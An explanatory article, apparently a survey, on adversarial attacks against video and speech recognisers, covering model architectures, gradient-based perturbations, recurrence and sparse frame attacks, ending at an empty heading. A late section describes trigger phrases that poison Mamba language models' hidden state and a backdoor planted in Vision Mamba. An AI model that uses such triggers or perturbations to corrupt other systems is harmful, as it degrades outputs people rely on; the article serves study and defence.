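# Adversarial attacks on video and speech recognition models

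## How video and speech models read a sequence of frames

A video recognition model takes a clip and returns a label for the action in it, while a speech recogniser takes a recording and returns text. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on examples. Both receive their input as a series of frames, which are still pictures in a video and short slices of sound in a recording. An adversarial attack changes those frames slightly to make the model produce an error, while a person would still see or hear much the same thing.

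Attackers try to make a video model mislabel a clip or a speech model mistranscribe an utterance. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) altered a single frame in a clip of somebody arranging flowers, and the model labelled the clip "peeling apples". In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added faint noise to recordings and made a recogniser transcribe them as phrases the researchers had chosen.

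Both attacks happen when a trained model is in use. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips false examples into the training data to corrupt the model's weights. For hidden voice commands, the attacker synthesises a new sound, sometimes at ultrasonic frequencies that people cannot hear, instead of altering an existing recording.

### Frames and features

A video clip is an array of T frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, with three numbers between 0 and 255 per pixel for red, green and blue. Two of the models that Hwang and colleagues attacked take 32 frames at a time. At 224 by 224 pixels per frame, a common size, the input contains 32 × 224 × 224 × 3, or about 4.8 million, numbers, and the attacker may change any of them. At 25 or 30 frames per second, each frame lasts 40 or 33 milliseconds.

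Sound starts out as a single list. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz the recording holds 16,000 numbers for each second, and each is a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Most recognisers convert this list into frequency features before the main network sees it. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*, give the usual order of steps:

1. The software boosts the high frequencies, whose energy fades fastest.
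2. It cuts the waveform into slices of about 25 milliseconds, short enough that the sound hardly changes within one.
3. It fades each slice at the edges, because a hard cut would smear energy across frequencies.
4. A Fourier transform replaces the samples of the slice with the strength of each frequency in it.
5. A bank of mel filters adds those strengths up into a few dozen bands. The bands follow human hearing, so they are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones.

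The logarithm of these band strengths is the log-mel spectrogram. Some recognisers apply one more transform to get a more compact set of numbers, called the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, divides audio into 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds and represents each frame with 80 mel bands (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). This reduces 30 seconds of sound from 480,000 samples to 3,000 frames of 80 numbers each. Later versions use 128 bands, according to *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to recordings with several speakers.

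Each audio frame covers 400 samples and the next begins 160 samples later, so any one sample falls into two or three frames. A video attacker can alter one frame without changing its neighbours, but an attacker who alters a waveform mostly cannot. Speech attackers can also choose whether to perturb the features or the waveform. Zhan and colleagues point out that an attacker who perturbs the features must then build a waveform that produces them. Carlini and Wagner avoided this step by computing how the model's error depends on each raw sample, including through the feature computation, and changing the samples directly.

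### Models for video

The oldest design that matters here joins two networks. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over each picture and condenses it into a list of numbers. A recurrent network (RNN) then reads those lists in order and carries a hidden state, its memory, from each step to the next. In symbols,

(sᵢ₊₁, yᵢ) = f(sᵢ, xᵢ), with s₀ = 0,

where xᵢ is the current frame, sᵢ the state that the earlier frames have left behind, and yᵢ the output at that step. The same function f runs at every step. For training, and for attacks, programmers unroll it into one long chain with a copy per time step.

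A plain recurrent network loses old information quickly. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) add gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state the network keeps and how much of the new frame it adds. Hwang and colleagues already listed the CNN with an LSTM among the "early attempts" in 2020, and it is now obsolete for action recognition.

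Its first successor dropped the running memory. A 3D convolution uses filters that extend over several frames as well as over an area of the picture. In the version of I3D that Hwang and colleagues tested, the first filters span five frames and 7 by 7 pixels and advance two frames at a time. The next layer again keeps every second step, so 32 frames shrink to eight steps, and further layers combine these into one label for the clip. (I3D stands for "inflated 3D": its designers took the flat filters of an image classifier and stretched them along the time axis.)

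Two-stream models run two networks in parallel, one on the colour frames and one on the optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. SlowFast also uses two streams, but gives both of them colour frames, sampled at different rates. One stream reads all 32 frames of a clip, and the other reads every fourth frame.

Transformers have since taken over much of this work. They use an operation called attention, which computes each output as a weighted mixture of all positions in the input, rather than applying fixed filters to neighbouring frames. The weights depend on the content. The newest models feed the output of such a network into a language model. The software samples some frames, perhaps one per second, and an image encoder turns each into a set of vectors. The language model takes in those vectors together with the user's question and writes its answer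 one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. General-purpose assistants that accept video in 2026 work broadly like this. The sampling matters to an attacker because a perturbation has no effect if it is in a frame that the software skips.

### Models for speech

Speech recognition went through more stages. Hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sound sequences, dominated from the 1990s. Neural networks began replacing parts of these models in about 2010, and later converted sound to text on their own.

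DeepSpeech, the system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, belongs to the first generation of these complete networks. It turns the waveform into 50 frames per second and passes them through an LSTM. For each frame, it computes a probability for every letter, the space and a blank. Its training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), scores a text without anyone having to mark which letter belongs to which frame. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues still counted DeepSpeech among the most popular recognisers of its type in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022). Few people would choose it today, but much of what researchers know about attacks on speech recognisers began with it.

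Whisper is an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder halves the 3,000 frames to 1,500, then applies attention across the entire 30 seconds. The decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, based on the encoded sound and the text so far. It stops when it produces a special end token, as described in the attack paper *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025). Other special tokens before the text specify the language, whether speech is absent, and whether to transcribe or translate. A plain frame-by-frame recogniser like DeepSpeech has none of these special tokens.

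*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognisers, with figures as of 27 March 2026, and sorts the open ones by decoder, the part that produces the text. It lists 32 with transformer decoders, 26 with CTC, 12 with a language model and 8 with a transducer (some hybrids appear twice). Of these 78 entries, 25 use Whisper's encoder or a variant of it. Whisper itself is no longer the most accurate recogniser. Its large version 3 gets 7.44 per cent of words wrong on average in short English recordings, against 5.42 per cent for the leader, Cohere Labs Transcribe. CTC was once used to train LSTMs, but in these systems it is usually paired with attention-based encoders.

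The leaderboard tests finished recordings, so it gives little information about live speech. Captions and voice assistants need a recogniser that writes while the speaker is still talking, and for this purpose recurrence has survived in the recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T). *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes its three parts. An encoder processes the sound, a recurrent prediction network processes the text so far, and a small joint network combines the two to give a probability for each possible symbol and for a blank. The transducer adds each symbol to the text and stays at the same frame until the result is a blank, when it moves to the next frame. This procedure, which *Chunk-wise Attention Transducers for Fast and Accurate Streaming Speech-to-Text* (2026) also describes, does not require the end of the sentence.

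Recurrent transducers are still used for live speech recognition in 2026. Ashraf (2026), in *Flash RNN-T*, calls the design "a practical choice for streaming speech recognition". The March 2026 release of NVIDIA's *nemotron-speech-streaming-en-0.6b* has an RNN-T decoder, and the company offers the model for voice assistants and live captions. It can process audio in chunks as short as 80 milliseconds, but its average error is then 8.43 per cent, compared with 6.93 per cent for chunks of 1.12 seconds. The recurrent part of Nemotron 3.5, a related multilingual model, is a two-layer LSTM, according to *Nemotron-3.5-ASR-Streaming-0.6B GGUF*, a page that distributes a converted copy.

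DeepSpeech ran its LSTM over the audio, whereas these transducers run theirs over the words already transcribed and use attention and convolution to process the audio.

Models other than transducers can also transcribe live speech. Whisper's fixed windows suit finished recordings better than live ones, but *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) notes that interactive use is still possible, with more delay and repeated computation. In *Confucius4-R2T2*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser built around a language model, for live use. Such a model tends to revise words it has already produced when it receives sound bit by bit, so they trained it to wait until it had received enough sound to determine the next word.

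### The adversarial example as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original input, f for the model and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. A targeted attack has a particular output t in view, and it looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise D(δ) subject to f(x + δ) = t,

where D measures the size of the change and x + δ must stay within the values that a picture or sound file can hold. An untargeted attack is content with any error, so its condition is f(x + δ) ≠ y, with y the correct output.

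The problem is hard to solve in this form because the output of f jumps from one label or sentence to another, with no slope to follow between jumps. Attackers therefore replace the condition with a loss J, which falls smoothly as the desired output becomes more probable, and minimise D(δ) + c · J(x + δ, t). The constant c sets how heavily failure is penalised relative to a larger change. Carlini and Wagner start from this formulation.

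Another common version starts by fixing a limit, ε, on how much any single number in the input may change. Within that limit, the attacker makes the loss for the correct answer as large as possible. This is often faster, but the perturbation may be larger than necessary.

By definition, a person must perceive an adversarial example much as they would the original input. Neither version measures human perception directly; D or ε is only a proxy for it.

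### The gradient sign step and its iterated form

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each input number, and each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that number grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed to keep only the signs:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

The attack changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A targeted attack changes each pixel by the same amount, but in the direction that lowers the loss for the target t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes this as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t)).

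Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to argue that such tiny changes can matter. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum shifts by ε · m · n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01 shift the sum by about 10.5, although no single input has changed visibly. Random noise of the same strength shifts the sum much less because its effects on the sum cancel out on average.

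Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough to linear for the explanation to hold. They listed the LSTM among the designs that behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. Their main evidence was that a method that takes so little computation works at all, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and that gradient can mislead once the input has moved. The iterated form takes N smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Hwang and colleagues use steps of ε/N, with two clips after each one: the first brings every pixel back into the range from 0 to 255, and the second keeps it within ε of its original value. For one pixel with value 120, ε = 8 and N = 4, the arithmetic might run

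single step: 120 − 8 = 112; iterated: 120 − 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 116.

At the third small step, the gradient at that pixel had changed sign, which the single step could not take into account. A pixel at 252 that should rise by 8 stops at 255. With steps of ε/N, the second clip has no effect because N steps add up to at most ε, but many attackers take larger steps and need it.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that the iterated attack gives better results than the single-step attack, and stresses that the single-step attack was designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation. A failed single-step attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

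### What the attacker knows and wants

All of this assumes access to the gradient. A white-box attacker can compute it because they know the model's structure and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting label or transcript, sometimes with a confidence score. They must use many queries to estimate how to change the input, or compute a perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers. Carlini and Wagner worked in the white-box setting and fed their audio files directly to the model, without a loudspeaker or microphone.

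Whether an attack is targeted can matter more in speech than in video. If a video model chooses among a few hundred labels, any wrong label may be enough for someone who wants to hide an action from it. In speech, an untargeted attack can succeed and still be worthless. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recogniser that writes "sentense" for "sentence". The survey by Zhan and colleagues gives a more serious example, in which "Accelerate!" is recognised as "Decelerate!".

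Attackers usually compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that works on many inputs, including inputs not used to compute it.

### Measures of success and of size

Studies of attacks on video models usually measure success by the fooling rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the model's answer becomes wrong. Hwang and colleagues define their attack on clips that the model already labelled correctly. A study that also counts clips the model mislabelled before the attack will report a higher rate for the same attack.

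For speech it is the word error rate (WER). With S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and N words in the correct transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If the speaker says "turn off the light" and the recogniser writes "turn on the red light", it has made one substitution and one insertion against four spoken words, so the WER is 50 per cent. The WER can exceed 100 per cent when the recogniser inserts a lot of text. An untargeted attacker wants a high WER against the correct transcript, while a targeted attacker wants a low WER against the target text.

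Word error rate (WER) weights all words equally, so transcribing "off" as "on" counts the same as transcribing "the" as "a". It also counts differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising such things as contractions lowered WER by up to 50 per cent on several datasets. Papers also define success differently. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the output matches the target phrase exactly, while Zhan and colleagues describe a convention under which any WER above a chosen threshold counts as success. A success rate based on that threshold doesn't measure how often an attack produces the exact target phrase.

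Papers often report the size of a video perturbation as the mean absolute perturbation, the average of |δ| over all pixels. This average doesn't show whether the change is spread across the clip or concentrated in a few frames. In a 32-frame clip, changing every pixel of one frame by 8 gives a mean of 8/32 = 0.25, the same as changing every pixel in the clip by 0.25. The mean also depends on whether a paper averages over the whole clip or only the changed frames.

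For sound Carlini and Wagner use relative decibels. They take the loudest sample of the perturbation and the loudest sample of the original, and compare the two on a logarithmic scale:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|).

Negative values mean that the perturbation is quieter than the recording. With their first method the mean was −31 dB, so the perturbation peaks at about 2.8 per cent of the amplitude of the speech (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028). They compare this difference to the one between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The values vary widely, though. The 95 per cent interval runs from −15 dB, or about 18 per cent of the peak amplitude, which is hard to call imperceptible, down to −45 dB, or about 0.6 per cent.

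Other papers report a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power across the recording and has the opposite sign, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation. Flipping the sign does not convert one scale into the other. A recording with one loud word and long pauses has a high peak but a low average, so steady noise beneath it looks fainter in relative decibels than in signal-to-noise ratio. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless restate Carlini and Wagner's range as a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 to 45 dB, so readers comparing attacks across papers have to check which measure each one reports.

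## How a change to one frame reaches later outputs

Because a recurrent network carries its state forward, a change to one frame can alter outputs long after that frame has passed. To exploit this, a white-box attacker needs the gradient of a late output with respect to an early frame. The usual method is the chain rule, which multiplies the local derivatives of the operations on the path from the output back to the input. Recurrence looked like an obstacle because the hidden state feeds back into itself, forming a loop in the network diagram that a path could follow without end.

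Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the loop by unrolling the network into one copy per time step. The path back from the copy for step 5 then runs through the copies for steps 4, 3, 2 and 1 and ends at a fixed starting state. They cite papers on this technique from 1988 and 1989. Programmers use the unrolled chain in training to calculate how the error depends on the weights, and an attacker uses it to calculate how the output depends on the frames.

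Goodfellow and colleagues had already applied their gradient sign step to one network with recurrent connections, although its inputs had a fixed size.

### The Jacobian through time

Take a plain recurrent network with hidden state h, and leave out constant offsets:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), yₜ = V hₜ.

W contains the weights for the previous state, U the weights for the current frame, and V the weights from the state to the output. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives J[i, j] = ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ, with one entry for each pair of input step i and output step j. When a frame contains many numbers, each entry is a block of derivatives.

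For a frame i that comes before output j, the entry follows from tracing a small change through the chain:

1. At step i the change enters the state through GᵢU, where Gᵢ holds the slopes of the tanh function at that step. Each slope lies between 0 and 1.
2. Every later step t multiplies the change by GₜW.
3. At step j the output weights V turn the change in the state into a change in the output.

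Multiplied together, with the latest step on the left, these give

J[i, j] = V · (Gⱼ W)(Gⱼ₋₁ W) … (Gᵢ₊₁ W) · Gᵢ U.

The brackets in the middle represent the network's memory, with one for each step between the frame and the output. If i = j, there are no brackets, and the entry is V Gⱼ U. If i is later than j, the entry is zero because the network computes yⱼ before it reads frame i.

The effect of a later frame on an earlier output is zero only if the network reads in one direction. A bidirectional network adds a second recurrent network that runs from the last frame to the first, so late frames also affect early outputs. Attention across a whole recording, as in Whisper's encoder, has the same effect.

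If the brackets shrink the change on average, the entry falls roughly geometrically with the distance j − i. This shrinkage causes plain recurrent networks to lose information from earlier frames, and the LSTM's gates reduce it. A network that retains information from an early frame for longer also retains the effect of a perturbation to that frame.

### Tests on film reviews and synthetic sequences

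Papernot and colleagues tested the method on text and artificial number sequences, not on video or sound. Their main target was an LSTM that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. It read each review word by word, averaged its outputs over all the words and classified the review from that average. They made the network misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the mean review length was 71.06 words.

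The 100 per cent success rate is less informative than it seems, because the attack keeps replacing words until the classification changes, with no limit on the number of replacements. The average number of words replaced, 9.18 or about 13 per cent of a review, is more informative, but it was measured on training reviews. Before the attack, the network classified all of these correctly but only 78.21 per cent of the test reviews, so it had partly memorised its training data. It remains unknown how many changes a new review would need.

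Words are also harder to change slightly than pixels or sound samples. An attacker can raise a pixel from 120 to 122, but cannot make such a small change to the word "film". The network represents each word as a list of 128 numbers, and most such lists correspond to no word. Papernot and colleagues therefore computed whether each of the 128 numbers should increase or decrease, then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose differences from the original best matched those directions. In one negative review this produced "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." A reader would notice the change at once, so the result hardly meets the usual definition of an adversarial example. Attackers can follow the gradient much more closely with video and audio.

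A second experiment used a plain recurrent network that produces a sequence. Inputs and outputs were ten steps long, and the researchers generated the training data so that each output step depended on the input one or two steps earlier. To change a chosen output step, they looked for input steps with a large Jacobian entry for that output and small entries for the others. In their example, they targeted one value at output step 5 and another at step 8, and the only important input changes were at steps 4 and 6. These delays of one and two steps match those built into the training data. The researchers left quantitative evaluation for later work, so the experiment illustrates the method but does not measure its reliability.

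### Ten frames worked through

A model with a single number as its state shows which frames are worth attacking. Let

hₜ = a · hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with h₀ = 0,

run it over ten frames, and let the final score be the average of h₁ to h₁₀. The factor a is the share of the old state that survives each step. If the attacker adds ε to frame 1, h₁ rises by ε, h₂ by aε, h₃ by a²ε, and h₁₀ by a⁹ε. The average therefore rises by

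ε · (1 + a + a² + … + a⁹) / 10.

With a = 0.9, the sum in the brackets is 6.51, so the average moves by about 0.65ε. The same change to frame 10 affects only h₁₀ and moves the average by 0.10ε, whatever the value of a. The table gives the shifts in multiples of ε and includes the case where the model uses only its last output, h₁₀.

| a | Average, frame 1 changed | Average, frame 5 changed | Average, frame 10 changed | Last output, frame 1 changed | Last output, frame 5 changed | Last output, frame 10 changed |
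|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 2.36 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

When a model with memory averages its outputs, altering an early frame changes the average more than altering a late one. At a = 0.9, an attacker who can alter only one frame has 6.5 times as much effect on the average by choosing the first frame instead of the last. Without memory, every frame has the same effect.

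If only the last output counts, later frames have more effect instead for any a below 1, because an early change has faded by the final state. Changing the last frame has about 2.6 times the effect of changing the first at a = 0.9, and about 500 times at a = 0.5. Early frames are the better choice under both rules only when a exceeds 1, so that the state amplifies its own past. An attacker therefore has to know both how the model combines its outputs and how long its state retains a change.

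Real networks are less regular, because the gates of an LSTM set a new survival factor at each step, depending on the frame, and some frames matter more to the answer than others. The review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked did average its outputs, but they did not report whether changing early words did more damage than changing late ones. Researchers have since measured the effect in video models.

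### Steering the state one step at a time

An attacker needs the complete sequence to compute a gradient through the unrolled chain. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) proposed a method that needs only the current frame and hidden state. The method comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system with an input. Here, the system is the network and the input is the perturbation.

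They choose a score S(h) that falls as the state approaches the region belonging to the correct class. At each step the attacker computes how the current frame affects the next state, how that state affects S, and pushes every input number by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises S:

δₜ = α · sign((∂hₜ/∂xₜ)ᵀ ∇S).

This is the gradient sign step confined to one time step. The formula no longer includes the product of memory terms, because the hidden state already contains the effect of all earlier perturbations. Each step takes the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, as it does when computing a single gradient through an unrolled network. The practical gain is therefore that the attacker can alter a live signal as it comes in.

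The drawback is that the attacker does not know the later input. This would not matter in the ten-frame model, since a push upwards at any frame raises every later output. In other networks, a push that helps now may work in the wrong direction later. Deka and colleagues used one artificial signal to compare this approach with an optimal-control program that knew the whole input. The two perturbations changed sign at about the same moments, and each made the network choose the wrong class with more than 94 per cent confidence.

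They also looked for conditions under which a perturbation is certain to exist. For this they treat the network as running in continuous time and follow the gap e between the perturbed and the original state:

de/dt = K e + M δ,

where K describes how the gap changes by itself and M how the perturbation acts on it. They prove that some perturbation makes the gap grow steadily if the matrix measure μ(−K) is negative throughout. The matrix measure is an upper limit on how fast any vector can grow under a matrix, so the condition means that every gap, in whatever direction, widens even without further interference.

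This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the ten-frame model it reduces to a > 1, yet the table shows perturbations working at a = 0.9 and a = 0.5. The condition is also hard to satisfy for long in a network that uses tanh, because the state always stays between −1 and 1, which leaves a gap little room to keep growing.

A version of the attack that updates its perturbation continuously needs a further assumption, that the input can act on every possible gap (Mᵀe is zero only if e is zero). Deka and colleagues call this assumption very mild when the state and the input have the same size. In all four networks they tested, however, the state was larger than the input, so the input had no direct effect on some gaps. The attacks often succeeded anyway, so the tests support the method more than the theorems do.

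In one test, a plain recurrent network read images of handwritten digits as sequences of 28 rows of pixels. Its accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 61.34 per cent with perturbations of 0.05 per pixel, to 29.76 per cent at 0.1 and to 10.29 per cent at 0.3, which is about the same as guessing.

Another test used readings from motion sensors worn on the body, which a GRU sorted into six activities. The success of a targeted attack depended heavily on the original and target activities. The attack turned "standing" into "sitting" every time and "sitting" into "standing" in 97.73 per cent of cases, but it never turned either of them into "lying down". Even without a target, it moved only 20.97 per cent of the "lying down" recordings to another class. The remaining tests were on sine waves and film reviews. The attack altered the reviews in a single pass from beginning to end, and the paper gives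 examples but no success rate for them.

### State-space models

Recurrence over the input has returned in state-space models, which some designers use in place of attention because their cost grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. A layer of this kind updates its state without a tanh:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ.

The ten-frame model is the smallest possible example, with A = a and B = C = 1. A layer's Jacobian entry has no slopes to account for, so it simplifies to C Aʲ⁻ⁱ B and is exact for perturbations of any size. The spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, takes the place of a and determines how fast the powers of A shrink or grow over many steps.

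In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used this to find the worst possible perturbation without a search. They studied Spacetime, a model that predicts a series such as electricity consumption from its recent past. If its nonlinear parts do nothing, the model reduces to one matrix H that turns inputs into forecasts. The most damaging perturbation of a given total size then lies along the leading right singular vector of H, the input direction that H stretches most. For the averaged ten-frame model at a = 0.9, this method spreads the perturbation over all the frames in proportion to their influence, so frame 1 gets 6.5 times as much as frame 10.

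Their formula also implies that the possible error can grow exponentially with input length if the spectral radius exceeds 1. In a small experiment on noisy sine waves, the error rose with length. But the encoder, the part that reads the input, had a spectral radius of only 0.87 to 0.93 in those runs, so an unstable encoder cannot explain the rise.

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, had earlier derived a lower limit on the average output error that rises with sequence length when A, B and C are fixed. The limit applies to perturbations whose mean is not zero, and it levels off when the spectral radius of A is below 1, as the sum 1 + a + a² + … does when a is below 1 in size. They also attacked five designs that read small images pixel by pixel. With ordinary training, all five fell below 1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a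 standard set of strong attacks. Ordinary convolutional networks are also easy to fool, so this result doesn't show that a recurrent state makes a model more vulnerable.

In Mamba, the best-known state-space model, a frame's influence is not a fixed number that the attacker can calculate in advance, because the model computes A and B from the current input at each step. Each frame adds its own content to the state and also sets how much of the old content survives, so a late frame can erase early ones. Suppose the ten-frame model worked this way and the attacker could lower a from 0.9 to 0.1 at frame 5 alone. Everything that frames 1 to 4 had contributed would then reach the later outputs at one ninth of its normal strength. Outputs before frame 5 still wouldn't change, and unrolling would still give the correct gradient.

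Qi and colleagues found that after one form of training on attacked images, Mamba's state-space layers, whose weights depend on the input, increased the difference between clean and attacked signals more than fortyfold, far more than layers with fixed weights did. They also argue that input-dependent weights may let the error explode, because the formula for B contains an inverse that becomes infinite as the step size approaches zero. This argument is weaker evidence than the measurements, because another factor in the formula shrinks at the same rate and keeps the exact product finite.

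Attacks on Mamba language models have exploited this forgetting. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) gave a model the abstract of a scientific paper, then a short trigger phrase, then six other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first. A reader would see the inserted trigger. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score of Mamba-2.8b fell by 62 per cent on average over seven triggers. Its score was already low before the attack, when it answered only 61.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and the five triggers with a significant effect reduced that figure by between 5.0 and 8.1 percentage points.

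A transformer of the same size did not get worse, but it was barely better than guessing to begin with. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that started with a perfect score and kept almost all of it, is the more useful comparison, although it had received extra training in following instructions and Mamba had not. Jamba, a much larger model that combines Mamba layers with attention, also withstood the seven triggers. Le Mercier and colleagues had expected attention to help, since it gives the model access to text that the recurrent state has lost.

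*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The attack uses text chosen to lower the spectral radius of Mamba's A from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy falls by 42 to 53 percentage points on tasks such as recall and code generation. The mechanism fits the ten-frame arithmetic, because after ten steps a factor of 0.98 leaves 82 per cent of the old state and a factor of 0.32 leaves about a thousandth of one per cent. A single independent researcher did the study, and his formula for how long memory lasts is loose, allowing more than a million tokens where he observed about a thousand at most.

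None of these experiments attacked a video or speech model. The nearest case is *BadViM* (2025), which targets Vision Mamba, a model that scans the patches of a single image into a recurrent state. However, *BadViM* plants a hidden trigger during training. In streaming transducers whose LSTM reads only the text transcribed so far, a perturbation in the audio can change the LSTM's state only by first changing a transcribed word.

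## Fooling a video model by changing a few frames

A perturbation is temporally sparse if it leaves most frames of a clip untouched, regardless of its amplitude. Raising every pixel of a 40-frame clip by 1 level out of 255 would go unnoticed, but it isn't sparse because it changes every frame. Changing a single frame by 40 levels is very sparse, despite the large amplitude.

Sparse perturbations appeal to attackers because each frame is on screen for only 33 or 40 milliseconds and perturbing fewer frames takes less computation. The hard part is choosing the frames. *TenAd* (2025) calls this choice critical to an attack's success, and an attacker who cannot compute gradients has to query the model to find the right frames. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that video recognition models remain vulnerable, and lists attacks that select frames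 and, in one case, regions within them.

### A norm that empties whole frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, describe their attack as the first on video. Their targets were CNNs followed by a recurrent network. For N clips xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, they look for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖₂,₁ − (1/N) · Σᵢ J(xᵢ + M · δ, yᵢ).

J is the loss for the correct label, and the minus sign means that the attack increases it. The constant λ sets how heavily a larger perturbation is penalized. M is the temporal mask, which multiplies every pixel of the perturbation in a frame by 1 if the attacker may change that frame and by 0 otherwise. With N = 1, the attack produces a perturbation for a single clip, and with many clips it produces a universal one. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target label and a plus sign.

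The l2,1 norm adds up one length per frame:

‖δ‖₂,₁ = ‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂,

where ‖δₜ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in frame t. Suppose the perturbations in two frames have lengths 3 and 4. The ordinary l2 norm treats all the pixels as one long list and gives √(9 + 16) = 5, while the l2,1 norm gives 7. If the attacker puts a perturbation of length 5 into one frame and leaves the other clean, both norms give 5. The l2 norm is therefore the same for both perturbations, but the l2,1 norm makes the spread-out one 40 per cent more expensive.

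The l2,1 norm also explains why the remaining frames end up with no perturbation at all. Adding a perturbation of length 0.1 to a third, still clean frame raises the l2 norm from 5 to only about 5.001, so almost any gain in the loss justifies the change. The same change raises the l2,1 norm from 7 to 7.1, as much as lengthening the perturbation in either of the other two frames by 0.1. If the gain in the loss is worth less than that increase, the best length for the third frame's perturbation is exactly zero.

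Within a single frame, the l2,1 norm behaves like the l2 norm, so it does not push the changes to individual pixels to zero. A norm that added up the absolute changes of all pixels would leave many pixels unchanged, but the changed ones could still be scattered over every frame.

The l2,1 norm has no gradient for a frame whose perturbation is zero, because the gradient formula divides by the l2 norm of that perturbation. Wei and colleagues therefore start the perturbation at 0.0001 instead of zero.

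The norm lets the optimisation choose which frames to change, whereas the mask fixes them in advance. Wei and colleagues measured fooling rates for different numbers of frames using masks that allow changes only at the start of the clip.

### Results on 40-frame clips

The experiments used UCF101, a collection of 13,320 short YouTube videos of 101 actions. With the l2,1 norm and no mask, the perturbation shrank as the clip went on. In one clip of a crawling baby, the last 20 frames had almost no perturbation, yet the model mislabelled each of them and classified the whole clip as "playing basketball". The perturbation also shrank over time with the ordinary l2 norm, so the l2,1 norm alone cannot explain why the perturbation was largest in the early frames. The pattern fits the ten-frame example in which the model averages its outputs.

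With the mask, the results were as follows.

| Frames changed, out of 40 | Fooling rate (per cent) | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7 | 1.93 |

The mean perturbation is almost 28 times as large with one changed frame as with 40. Wei and colleagues do not specify which frames they average over, but it is probably only the changed ones. If they averaged over the whole clip, the single changed frame would differ from the original by about 77 levels per pixel (1.93 × 40), which anyone could see, yet they describe the two frames as looking the same. Multiplying the mean by the number of changed frames gives totals of about 2.8, 4.9, 4.2 and 1.9, so the one-frame attack makes a smaller total change (1.9) than the attack on all 40 frames (2.8).

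Attacking one frame took 0.09 seconds per iteration, compared with 2.85 seconds for all 40. To save time, Wei and colleagues took the first 20 frames, computed a perturbation as if these were the entire clip, and put the altered frames back. The l2 norm worked better here than the l2,1 norm, which tends to leave the later frames of the short clip unperturbed, so less of the perturbation's effect carries over into the unchanged frames. A universal perturbation computed on training videos fooled the model on 95.2 per cent of test videos.

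### Does a longer memory make a model easier to fool?

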